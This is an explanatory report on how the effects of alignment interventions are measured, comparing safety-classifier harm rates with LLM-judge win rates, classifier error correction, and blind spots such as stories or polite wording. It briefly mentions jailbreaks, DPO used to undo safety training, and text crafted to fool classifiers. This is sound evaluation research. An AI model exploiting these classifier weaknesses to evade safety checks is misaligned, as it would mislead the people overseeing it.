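# Classifier Scores and LLM-Judge Win Rates as Measures of Alignment Interventions

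## Alignment interventions and two ways of scoring them

An alignment intervention is a change to a language model meant to alter its behaviour, usually so that it gives fewer harmful answers. To test it, researchers run the same prompts through the model before and after the change and score the answers, mostly in one of two ways. One is to have a safety classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless, assess each answer by itself. This gives a harm rate, the share of answers labelled harmful. The other is to have an LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate other models' answers, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. This gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is picked. Researchers cite either number as evidence that a model has become safer, but the two measure different things and can rank the same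 interventions differently.

### Three kinds of intervention

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with one good answer, and training makes that answer more probable. In direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023), each example is a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far the new model drifts. DPO favours whichever answer is marked as preferred, whether it is safe or unsafe. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it both to undo a model's safety training, by marking the unsafe answer in each pair as preferred, and to restore that training,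 by marking the safe one.

Their results also show that training meant to make a model safer can make it less safe, so its effect has to be measured. They tried to remove the safety training from open models with six fine-tuning methods, then used the same six methods to restore it. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the repair sometimes raised the share of unsafe answers. Google's Gemma 2 had resisted nearly every attempt to remove its safety training and was still fairly safe, but three of the six repair methods made it less safe. Fine-tuning for unrelated purposes carries a similar risk. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites earlier studies in which benign training data weakened a model's safeguards.

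A safety edit changes a model's weights directly, without ordinary training. One common recipe starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model to behave badly. The researcher subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights, treats the difference as a rough description of the bad behaviour, and subtracts some multiple of it from the original model. Another recipe finds a direction associated with the behaviour in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word, and alters the weight matrices so that their outputs have no component in that direction. Either edit takes seconds once the difference or direction has been found, but neither involves a training loss that would show whether the behaviour is receding. The model also uses the edited weights for other tasks, so the edit may damage unrelated abilities.

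Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations at one or more layers while it generates text, without changing its weights. The vector is often the average difference between the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and abusive ones. The researcher chooses the vector's strength, which has no effect if it is too low and makes the output repetitive or nonsensical if it is too high. The "before" model is the same model without the vector, which makes the comparison easy, but the researcher has to measure each strength separately.

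In all three cases, a score for the changed model means almost nothing without the original model's score. A harm rate of 6 per cent is a success if the original model's rate was 30 per cent, but a failure if it was 5 per cent.

### One prompt through both procedures

Suppose a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to make it stop. The original model suggests crushing sleeping pills into mince and throwing it over the fence. After the intervention, the model replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

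In the classifier procedure, a program gives the classifier the question and the original answer, though some classifiers take only the answer. The classifier returns either a label or a score, such as 0.91, that a threshold converts into a label. In this case the label is "harmful". The program then submits the new answer in a separate run, so that neither label depends on the other, and this time the label is "harmless".

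In the judge procedure, the program writes a single prompt containing the question, both answers labeled A and B, and an instruction to decide which is better. The judge often writes a few lines of reasoning before giving its verdict. If one answer advises drugging a dog and the other flatly refuses, the judge will probably choose the refusal.

So far the procedures agree. If the original model had instead suggested keeping a record of the barking and taking it to the neighbour, then to the council, the classifier would label that answer harmless and would still label the refusal harmless. The judge, however, would probably prefer the original model's answer because it is both harmless and useful, so the same refusal would go from a win to a loss.

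Over many prompts, the classifier's labels give a harm rate for each model, while the judge's verdicts give a single win rate for the pair. In an invented example with 200 prompts, the classifier flags 60 of the original model's answers and 12 of the changed model's, so the measured harm rate falls from 30 to 6 per cent. The judge prefers the changed model 110 times and the original 60 times, and calls 30 ties. With ties counted as half, the changed model's win rate is 125 out of 200, or 62.5 per cent. Because the classifier scores each model separately, a third model can be added later without rescoring the first two. The win rate does not measure how much harm there is, since 62.5 per cent could arise between two models that never give a harmful answer or between two that always do.

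Huang and colleagues precisely define the kind of quantity that a classifier's rate estimates. Their "alignment score" is the probability that a prompt drawn at random from some distribution, together with the model's answer, falls within a set that counts as aligned. If "aligned" means "harmless", the harm rate is one minus this score. In practice nobody can list the aligned set, so Huang and colleagues use a judge model to decide membership and estimate the probability from sampled answers. The score describes a single model, but it depends on the prompts. The same model has a low harm rate on cookery questions and a higher one on questions chosen to provoke harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues used 1,900 such provoking questions from four public test sets, and their "unsafety score" is the number of unsafe answers divided by 1,900.

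*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a 2024 benchmark that is a full-scale example of pairwise comparison. It compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4. For each question, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It makes the comparison twice, with the answers in swapped order, because order can affect the verdict. This gives 1,000 judgments per model. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, is used to turn these judgments into a final score, and resampling them gives a margin of error. To test an intervention this way, a researcher can compare the old and new models' win rates against the fixed opponent, without matching the two models directly.

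### Instrument and format

The two procedures differ in both instrument and format, though their usual names don't separate the two. The instrument is either a classifier trained for the labelling task or a general LLM given instructions in a prompt. The format is either absolute scoring, in which the instrument assigns a label or number to one answer at a time, or pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Either instrument can be used with either format.

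| Instrument | Absolute scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Detoxify, Llama Guard | Rare in safety work; PairRM for general quality |
| Prompted LLM | An LLM grading each answer from 0 to 100 | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |

Detoxify is a small open-source model that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower categories such as threats and insults. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned only to mark prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and name the type of hazard, so it counts here as a trained classifier. To grade answers from 0 to 100, a researcher describes the scale in a prompt and asks a general LLM for a number. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 when they described emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each have an LLM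 compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

The top right cell of the table is nearly empty. PairRM, a small ranking model from 2023, reads two answers together and estimates which one people would prefer, but it measures general quality rather than safety. A researcher could produce a win rate by scoring two answers separately with Detoxify and counting the less toxic one as the winner, but the format would still be absolute because the classifier reads one answer at a time.

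Names in the literature are an unreliable guide to any of this. Zhang and colleagues write that they use "LLM-as-a-judge", a phrase that many readers will associate with win rates. Their judge is a majority vote among Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o-mini, two trained classifiers and one prompted LLM, and each of the three labels single answers. Their number is a harm rate. (On a sample that people also labelled, agreement with the vote was 0.84.)

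A study that compares a classifier's harm rate with an LLM judge's win rate therefore changes both the instrument and the format. Suppose a safety edit cuts the harm rate from 30 to 6 per cent, but the edited model wins only 45 per cent of its comparisons with the original. The LLM may be detecting something in the answers that the classifier misses. Or it might have labelled every answer as the classifier did, and the result differed only because it had to choose between two answers. A further run can distinguish these explanations, which the two numbers alone cannot. The same LLM could label each answer separately, which changes only the format, or label the same answers as the classifier under the same definition of harm, which changes only the instrument.

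A classifier labels whether an answer is harmful, while an LLM judge is usually prompted to choose the better answer, which may be better because it is fuller, clearer or more polite. Feuer and colleagues describe the preferences behind such benchmarks as undifferentiated, meaning that the judge need not base its choice on any stated criterion. A researcher can fix much of this by rewriting the prompt, for instance by telling the judge to consider only safety. Changing a trained classifier's definition of harm is harder because the definition comes from the training labels, so it generally requires labelling new data and retraining. But rewriting the judge's prompt does not remove any priorities the LLM already has, which Feuer and colleagues call implicit bias, in contrast to the explicit bias that the instructions introduce.

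### Where the two practices came from

Absolute scoring with classifiers grew out of the moderation of online comments. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released its Perspective tool in 2017 to help websites find abusive comments, and later published large sets of labelled comments for programming competitions. Around 2020, researchers began using these tools on machine-written text. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark released that year, gave language models about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and used Perspective to score the toxicity of their continuations. Detoxify, trained on Jigsaw's comments and released the same year, let anyone run a similar test without Google's service. These classifiers were trained on comments people wrote to each other under news articles, which differ considerably from an assistant's calm explanation of how to do something dangerous. Llama Guard, released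 in December 2023, was designed to classify conversations between users and assistants.

LLM judges spread in 2023 for a different reason. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off what Feuer and colleagues call an avalanche of new preference-optimization methods. Their inventors needed to show that people would like the resulting models better, but asking people was slow and expensive, so they used GPT-4 instead. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench both appeared in 2023. (MT-Bench is often listed among the preference benchmarks, but by default its judge grades single answers from 1 to 10, so it belongs in the bottom left cell of the table.) The case for these benchmarks was that they agreed with human preference. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Eight models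 is a small sample, but the agreement is strong enough to explain the benchmarks' popularity. By 2024 many papers reported little else, and some cited such scores as evidence that their method reduced harm. Agreement with people's general preferences does much less to support that use.

### What developers report now

The companies that build the largest models publish a system card with each major release, describing the model's tests and risks. The cards from the second half of 2026 rely on absolute scores for harmful content. The primary metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a "safe completion rate", the share of difficult conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's policies. OpenAI also reports how the model handles legitimate requests, because a model could reach a perfect rate by refusing everything. Anthropic's card for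 Claude Opus 5 likewise pairs a harmless-response rate on harmful requests with an over-refusal rate on benign ones. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives a safety score of 0.980 for GPT-6 Sol, a smaller OpenAI model, on prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, against 0.954 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These before-and-after comparisons of an old and a new model are valid only if everything else stays the same. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so it reruns the older models. It also built the test conversations around cases that existing models handled badly, so the error rates are weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use.

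OpenAI has a separate method for ordinary use, which it applied two months earlier in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It then did the same with GPT-5.5 and compared the two models' rates of disallowed replies. Both models answered the same users, but the format is still absolute because no grader chose between two replies. The predicted share of replies with disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent, and the share of disallowed replies on mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI counted both changes as statistically significant, but it used a lenient threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories it tested, so one of them could well be due to chance. Either change would have barely affected a win rate. Two more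 bad replies in every 10,000 would lower it by 0.02 percentage points, even if each turned a win into a loss.

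## What a safety classifier's score measures

A harm rate can register a change of two answers in 10,000, which would hardly show in a win rate. But the measured harm rate is the share of answers a classifier flags, and classifiers flag some harmless answers and miss some harmful ones. The true harm rate is the share of answers that are harmful, which nobody knows unless people read them all. The gap between the two rates depends on both the classifier's error rates and how common harm is, so a classifier that estimates the harm rate well for a model that often produces harmful answers can estimate it poorly for one that rarely does.

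### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most classifiers compute a score before they give a label. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) gives the formula for a language model that answers a question about harm with a single word. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. A threshold then turns the score into a label. At a threshold of 0.5, the label is the more likely of the two words.

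A researcher can summarise the scores of many answers as a measured harm rate, the share of answers above a threshold, or as a mean score. The two measures can rank the safety of models differently. Suppose model A gives nine answers that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.95, while all ten of model B's answers score 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, A has the higher harm rate (10 per cent against zero) but the lower mean score (0.14 against 0.30). At the same threshold, an intervention that moves many answers from 0.55 to 0.45 cuts the harm rate sharply but lowers the mean only slightly, while one that moves them from 0.95 to 0.60 lowers the mean without changing the harm rate.

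The mean score estimates the share of harmful answers only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30 per cent of answers scoring 0.30 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. The scores also do not measure severity. A score of 0.95 normally means that the label "harmful" is very probable, and even a mild insult can meet that description.

Researchers choose the threshold, and it is not always a single number. To measure emergent misalignment, Huang and colleagues had a model grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted grades of 4 and 5 as misaligned. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Their evaluator, a group of prompted LLMs, gives each answer two grades from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much it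 helps someone commit it. In most categories, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so an answer that applauds burglary without giving instructions gets the same label as one that disapproves of burglary but explains how to pick the lock.

Raising a classifier's threshold makes it flag fewer harmful answers and fewer harmless ones, so its error rates depend on the threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, gives its evaluator's error rates at a threshold of 0.5 for one part of the grading and 0.75 for two others. Those rates don't carry over to a study that uses the same evaluator with different settings.

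### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

To find out how often a classifier errs, researchers have people label a sample of the answers and compare the labels. Each answer then falls into one of four groups: harmful and flagged (a true positive, TP), harmful but missed (a false negative, FN), harmless but flagged (a false positive, FP), or harmless and passed (a true negative, TN). Three ratios summarise the counts:

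precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Medical statisticians call recall "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for one minus the false-positive rate. Recall is calculated only from harmful answers and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so neither depends on how common harm is. Precision is calculated from both kinds, so it falls when harm becomes rarer, even if the classifier treats every answer as before.

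All three ratios treat the human labels as correct, so their validity depends on the definition of harm behind those labels. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies seldom define harm. In a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Whether a classifier is right to flag that answer depends on a definition of harm that was never written down.

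Even with a clear definition, a measured harm rate can differ from the true rate because of two kinds of error, which Huang and colleagues separate. Sampling error arises because the researcher tests only some of the possible prompts. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. For a measured rate of 24 per cent, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 prompts, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. Classifier error is the gap between the classifier's labels and the correct ones. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this error and only makes the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated an imperfect judge on 1,000 test answers at a time. The usual confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except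 at a few values.

Huang and colleagues describe their own evaluators' classifier error as small, but how much a small error matters depends on the harm rate. If the true harm rate is 2 per cent, a classifier that catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones would give a measured rate of about 5 per cent.

### A calibration study of four instruments

Gao's study, from June 2026, measured these ratios on 596 answers from the validation set of *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests that comes with its own trained classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier and three small open LLMs on these answers. Each LLM got a short instruction to judge whether the answer complied with the harmful request, and replied "Yes" or "No". All four instruments labelled single answers,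 so the study compares different instruments using the same format.

Gao gives precision and recall for each, and the remaining figures here are calculated from them. The three LLMs caught 175, 47 and 16 harmful answers. Dividing these counts by the recalls gives about 270 harmful answers in the set, which leaves 326 harmless ones. Given its recall and precision, the classifier caught 263 of the 270 harmful answers and also flagged about 52 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 52/326, or 0.16.

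| Instrument | Flagged | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 263 | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.13 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.01 | 3% |

The true harm rate of the set is 270/596, or 45 per cent. The four instruments produce harm rates between 3 and 53 per cent from the same answers. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the judges but misses more than four-fifths of the harmful answers.

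The low recalls don't show that LLM judges in general miss most harm. The three models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, Gao ran them in a compressed 4-bit form, and each was given only the first 512 tokens of an answer. Gao also didn't tune the instruction and concedes that its wording may explain part of the low recall. The comparison favoured the classifier, since the test set exists to validate classifiers of this kind. *HarmBench* reports 93.2 per cent agreement between the classifier and human labels, while Gao found 90.1 per cent, or about 18 more errors. Compression explains at most part of the gap, because Gao's copy of the classifier differed from the benchmark's stored labels on only about eight answers.

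### What the errors do to a harm rate

Let h be the true harm rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A share h of the answers is harmful, and the classifier flags a fraction r of those. A share 1 − h is harmless, and the classifier flags a fraction f of those. The measured rate m is the sum:

m = h × r + (1 − h) × f

This rearranges to m = f + h × (r − f). A model that never gives a harmful answer still has a measured rate of f, and a model that gives only harmful answers has a measured rate of r. Every other model's measured rate falls between those two values.

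The HarmBench classifier flags 97.4 per cent of harmful answers (r = 0.974) and 16 per cent of harmless ones (f = 0.16). Suppose an intervention cuts the true harm rate from 10 to 2 per cent. Before it, the classifier would flag 97 of the 100 harmful answers in a sample of 1,000 and 144 of the 900 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 24 per cent. Afterwards, it would flag 19 of the 20 harmful answers and 157 of the 980 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 18 per cent. The measured rate would fall by about a quarter, although the true rate fell by four fifths.

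Most of the flags in the later measurement are mistakes. Precision was 0.835 in Gao's set, where almost half the answers were harmful. It is 40 per cent (97 of 241 flags) when the true harm rate is 10 per cent, and 11 per cent (19 of 176) when the true rate is 2 per cent. The same classifier is less precise at 2 per cent than at 10 per cent because there is much less harm to find and slightly more harmless text to flag by mistake.

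The direction of the bias also depends on h. Lee and colleagues derive the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, which is f / (f + 1 − r) in this report's notation. The measured rate is too high when h is below this value and too low when h is above it. For the HarmBench classifier the value is 86 per cent, so the classifier overstates the harm of almost any model that a developer would consider releasing. For Phi-3.5-mini it is 26 per cent, so that judge would make a fairly safe model look worse than it is and a dangerous one look better.

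When harm is rare, false positives distort the measured harm rate far more than missed harm does. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) expresses the error as a proportion of the true harm rate, h. Missed harm contributes 1 − r, where r is recall, and this is the same at every harm rate. False positives contribute roughly f / h, where f is the false positive rate, and this grows without limit as h falls. At a true rate of 2 per cent, the HarmBench classifier's misses lower the measured rate by less than 3 per cent of the true rate, while its false positives raise it by almost eight times the true rate, so the measured rate is nearly nine times the true one. High recall is therefore a poor reason to trust a classifier on a model that is already fairly safe.

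### Correcting for known errors

Solving the same equation for h gives an estimate of the true rate from the measured one:

h = (m − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it converts the measured rates of 24 and 18 per cent back to the true rates of 10 and 2 per cent.

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the classifier's precision. On Gao's own answers this gives 44 per cent (53 per cent times 0.835), close to the true 45. Lee and colleagues show why such corrections fail elsewhere. Precision is the probability that a flagged answer is harmful, which depends on how common harm was in the labelled sample. Recall and the false-positive rate condition on the true label instead, so they can stay the same when the harm rate changes.

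Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, has a related weakness. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples its estimates vary less than those of the Rogan–Gladen correction. In its basic form, the method finds how far the classifier's harm rate exceeds the human one on a labelled sample, and subtracts that excess from the measured rate. But the excess also depends on how many answers are harmful. It was 7.5 percentage points in Gao's set and is nearly 16 when only 2 per cent of answers are harmful. The method therefore needs labelled answers that resemble the ones under test, which in practice means new labels for each model.

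Applied to the worked example with Gao's labels, the three corrections give very different results.

| True harm rate | Measured rate | Multiplied by 0.835 | Minus 7.5 points | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.1% | 20.2% | 16.6% | 10% |
| 2% | 17.6% | 14.7% | 10.1% | 2% |

The last column is exact because the example assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Real error rates may differ. Maple and colleagues checked their evaluator against 859 human-labelled answers, and it flagged 37.9 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 16.4 per cent of the harmful ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged only 11.08 per cent of answers to plain prompts and 18.65 per cent of answers to jailbreaks. Both figures are too low for a false-positive rate of 37.9 per cent, so the correction gives impossible harm rates of about −59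 and −42 per cent. The evaluator's false-positive rate on the benchmark's answers can't have been above about 11 per cent for plain prompts or 19 per cent for jailbreaks, so the labelled answers must have been unusually hard to judge. They came from only 15 underlying requests, against 264 in the benchmark, and from a different set of models. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise.

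A negative corrected rate is evidence that an error rate used in the correction may be wrong. Some researchers replace it with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does whenever its measured rate falls below the labelling model's false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent. That gives a possible rate but hides the evidence. The correction is also useless when the instrument flags nothing, because it can't turn a measured rate of zero into a positive one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which an LLM judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

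Dividing by r − f also magnifies any error in m or f. For the HarmBench classifier the divisor is 0.81, which magnifies errors only slightly, but for Qwen2.5-3B it is 0.05, and an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of about 19 points. Gao's 326 human-labelled harmless answers give the classifier's false-positive rate only to within about two points either way, so a corrected harm rate of 2 per cent could easily be zero or 4, however many prompts the researcher runs.

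### When the ranking of interventions survives

A researcher who only wants to know which of two interventions works better may not need the correction. If the classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate on both models' answers, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the false-positive floor:

m_A − m_B = (h_A − h_B) × (r − f)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this relation for judges that mark answers right or wrong. As long as recall exceeds the false-positive rate, ranking models by expected measured rate gives the same order as ranking them by true harm rate. However, the differences between models shrink. In the worked example, a true difference of 8 points becomes 6.5 with the HarmBench classifier and about 0.4 with Qwen2.5-3B. Sampling error would easily exceed a 0.4-point difference.

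*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI-designed drugs, notes that the floor cancels in a difference but pulls a ratio towards 1, most strongly when the true rate is small. This affects safety grades based on ratios. Maple and colleagues divide each model's violation rate by that of a reference model, partly to absorb errors that all the models share. They grade the result "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5 and "Poor" from 3 upwards. Suppose the reference model has a true rate of 2 per cent and another model 10 per cent. The true ratio is 5, which is "Poor". With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the measured rates would be 17.6 and 24.1 per cent, a ratio of about 1.4, and the second model would be graded "Good".

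Equal error rates are a strong assumption, because interventions often change how a model writes as well as what it is willing to say. If the error rates move, the change in the measured rate has three parts:

change in m = (r − f) × change in h + new h × change in r + (1 − new h) × change in f

Here r and f are the values for the original model. Suppose that activation steering makes a model's tone gentle and indirect, and its true harm rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent. The classifier catches 97.4 per cent of the original model's blunt harmful answers but only 60 per cent of the steered model's polite harmful answers, and its false-positive rate stays at 0.16. The extra harm adds 4 points to the measured rate and the drop in recall subtracts 9. The measured rate falls from 32 to 27 per cent, so the intervention appears to have reduced harm.

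A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two equally harmful systems and still produce different measured rates of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. The judge flags 46 per cent of the first system's answers as harmful and 60 per cent of the second's. From these figures, its recall works out to 0.76 and its false-positive rate to 0.16 on the first system, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both, but most of its mistakes on the first are harmful answers it misses, while most on the second are harmless answers it flags.

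Correcting both systems with a single pair of error rates would widen the false gap between them. With the error rates from the system measured at 46 per cent, the Rogan–Gladen formula returns 50 per cent for that system and 73 per cent for the other, so the gap grows from 14 points to 23. Fiedler found the same effect in real data, with an LLM judging answers to biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to favour either model. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels put Gemma ahead by about 15 points, three times its real lead.

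The true harm rate determines whether a shift in recall or in the false-positive rate distorts the measured harm rate more. In the three-part formula, the change in recall is multiplied by the new harm rate, so at a true rate of 2 per cent even a complete loss of recall would lower the measured rate by less than 2 points. At that rate, a change in the false-positive rate counts almost in full. Suppose a fine-tune cuts true harm from 6 to 2 per cent and also teaches the model to name the danger before it declines. If that wording raises the classifier's false-positive rate from 16 to 20 per cent, the measured harm rate rises from 20.9 to 21.5 per cent even though the true rate fell.

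## What safety classifiers miss

Safety classifiers learn whatever features of their training examples predict the label. Some of these features, such as step-by-step instructions for making a weapon, are related to harm. Others, such as a blunt tone or the word "gay", only happened to accompany harm in the training data. An intervention can change either kind, and the harm rate doesn't show which ones changed. It also doesn't measure anything the classifier never learned to label, including whether an answer is useful.

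### Changes in style and source

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how much style alone shifts the error rates of four trained classifiers: the HarmBench classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. An annotator who could not see the original labels judged the rewritten answers and agreed with those labels almost every time, so the rewriting had left the harm in place. The classifiers' error rates still changed, most of all for the stories.

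| Classifier | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose by 0.24. The set had only 50 harmful answers, so this means 12 more misses, which is too many to attribute to chance. WildGuard missed five more, which could be chance. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 24 per cent, while bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

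Suppose an intervention makes a model answer in stories but leaves its true harm rate at 10 per cent. Given the error rates in the table, the rate measured by the HarmBench classifier would fall from 29 to 19 per cent, while the rate measured by Llama Guard 3 would rise from 20 to 26 per cent. A researcher would report an improvement with the first classifier and a setback with the second, although the true harm rate had not changed. Most of each change comes from false positives and rests on only three or four harmless answers, so the directions are less certain than the rise in missed harm.

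The results also contain the best reply to the worry about style. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in stories than in the original answers, so the weakness belongs to particular classifiers and a researcher can test for it before choosing one. Few interventions change a model's style as much as turning its answers into stories would. (Eiras and colleagues also showed that text added on purpose to deceive a classifier can make it miss every harmful answer.)

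Classifiers can also fail on answers from unfamiliar models or to unusual prompts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, either plainly or with one of four jailbreak methods, and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers. They compared these labels with the output of the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, accuracy was close to chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58 per cent of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A different threshold would not have solved the problem. On the Llama model's answers, JailJudge gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one between 48 and 64 per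 cent of the time, depending on the attack.

These figures don't describe accuracy on ordinary output, because Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the answers that StrongREJECT, another trained scorer, had flagged as harmful. This selection removed the plain refusals that almost any classifier would label correctly. Of the flagged answers, 1,437 (21.6 per cent) were harmful and 5,205 (78.4 per cent) were false alarms. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages.)

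In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and StrongREJECT flags 90 of those along with 90 harmless ones. A second classifier is right on 90 of these 180 flagged answers, no better than a coin flip. It passes all of the other 820, of which 810 are harmless and 10 are harmful. Its accuracy is therefore 90 per cent overall but 50 per cent on the flagged answers.

The audit strongly supports the narrower conclusion that trained classifiers are poor at checking one another's flags. For several kinds of request, the four classifiers agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Agreement from a second classifier is therefore little evidence that the first one's flags are right.

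*FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test of models in financial scenarios, reports a much better result for a judge on answers to jailbreaks. For each jailbreak method, three annotators trained in finance labelled about 50 answers that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed. The judge, a prompted Qwen3 32B, agreed with them 93.6 per cent of the time, with a recall of 91.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4.2 per cent. However, sampling equal numbers of flagged and passed answers overstates recall when flags are rare. The published figures imply that about 9 per cent of the passed answers were harmful. If the judge flagged a tenth of a model's answers, and 9 per cent of the rest were harmful, it would miss nearly half of the harmful answers.

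Neither sample shows how well a classifier performs on a model after an intervention. Schwinn and colleagues didn't test any defences, and they warn that some could make judging even harder. One of these, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to produce meaningless text when it receives an unsafe request. A researcher can only measure the classifier's accuracy before and after an intervention by having people label a random sample of answers from both the original and the changed model, including answers that the classifier marked as safe.

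### Words mistaken for harm

Much online abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in comments labelled toxic than in others. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English also tend to misjudge it as toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that classifiers learn both patterns from their training labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect, so part of the problem lay in the labels.

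Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, showed how this affects before-and-after comparisons. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on web text and tried three ways to make it less toxic: filtering the training data, rejecting toxic outputs, and steering the model's activations with a toxicity classifier. For each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 25 continuations with Perspective. Combining all three methods reduced the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 from 44 per cent to 1 per cent.

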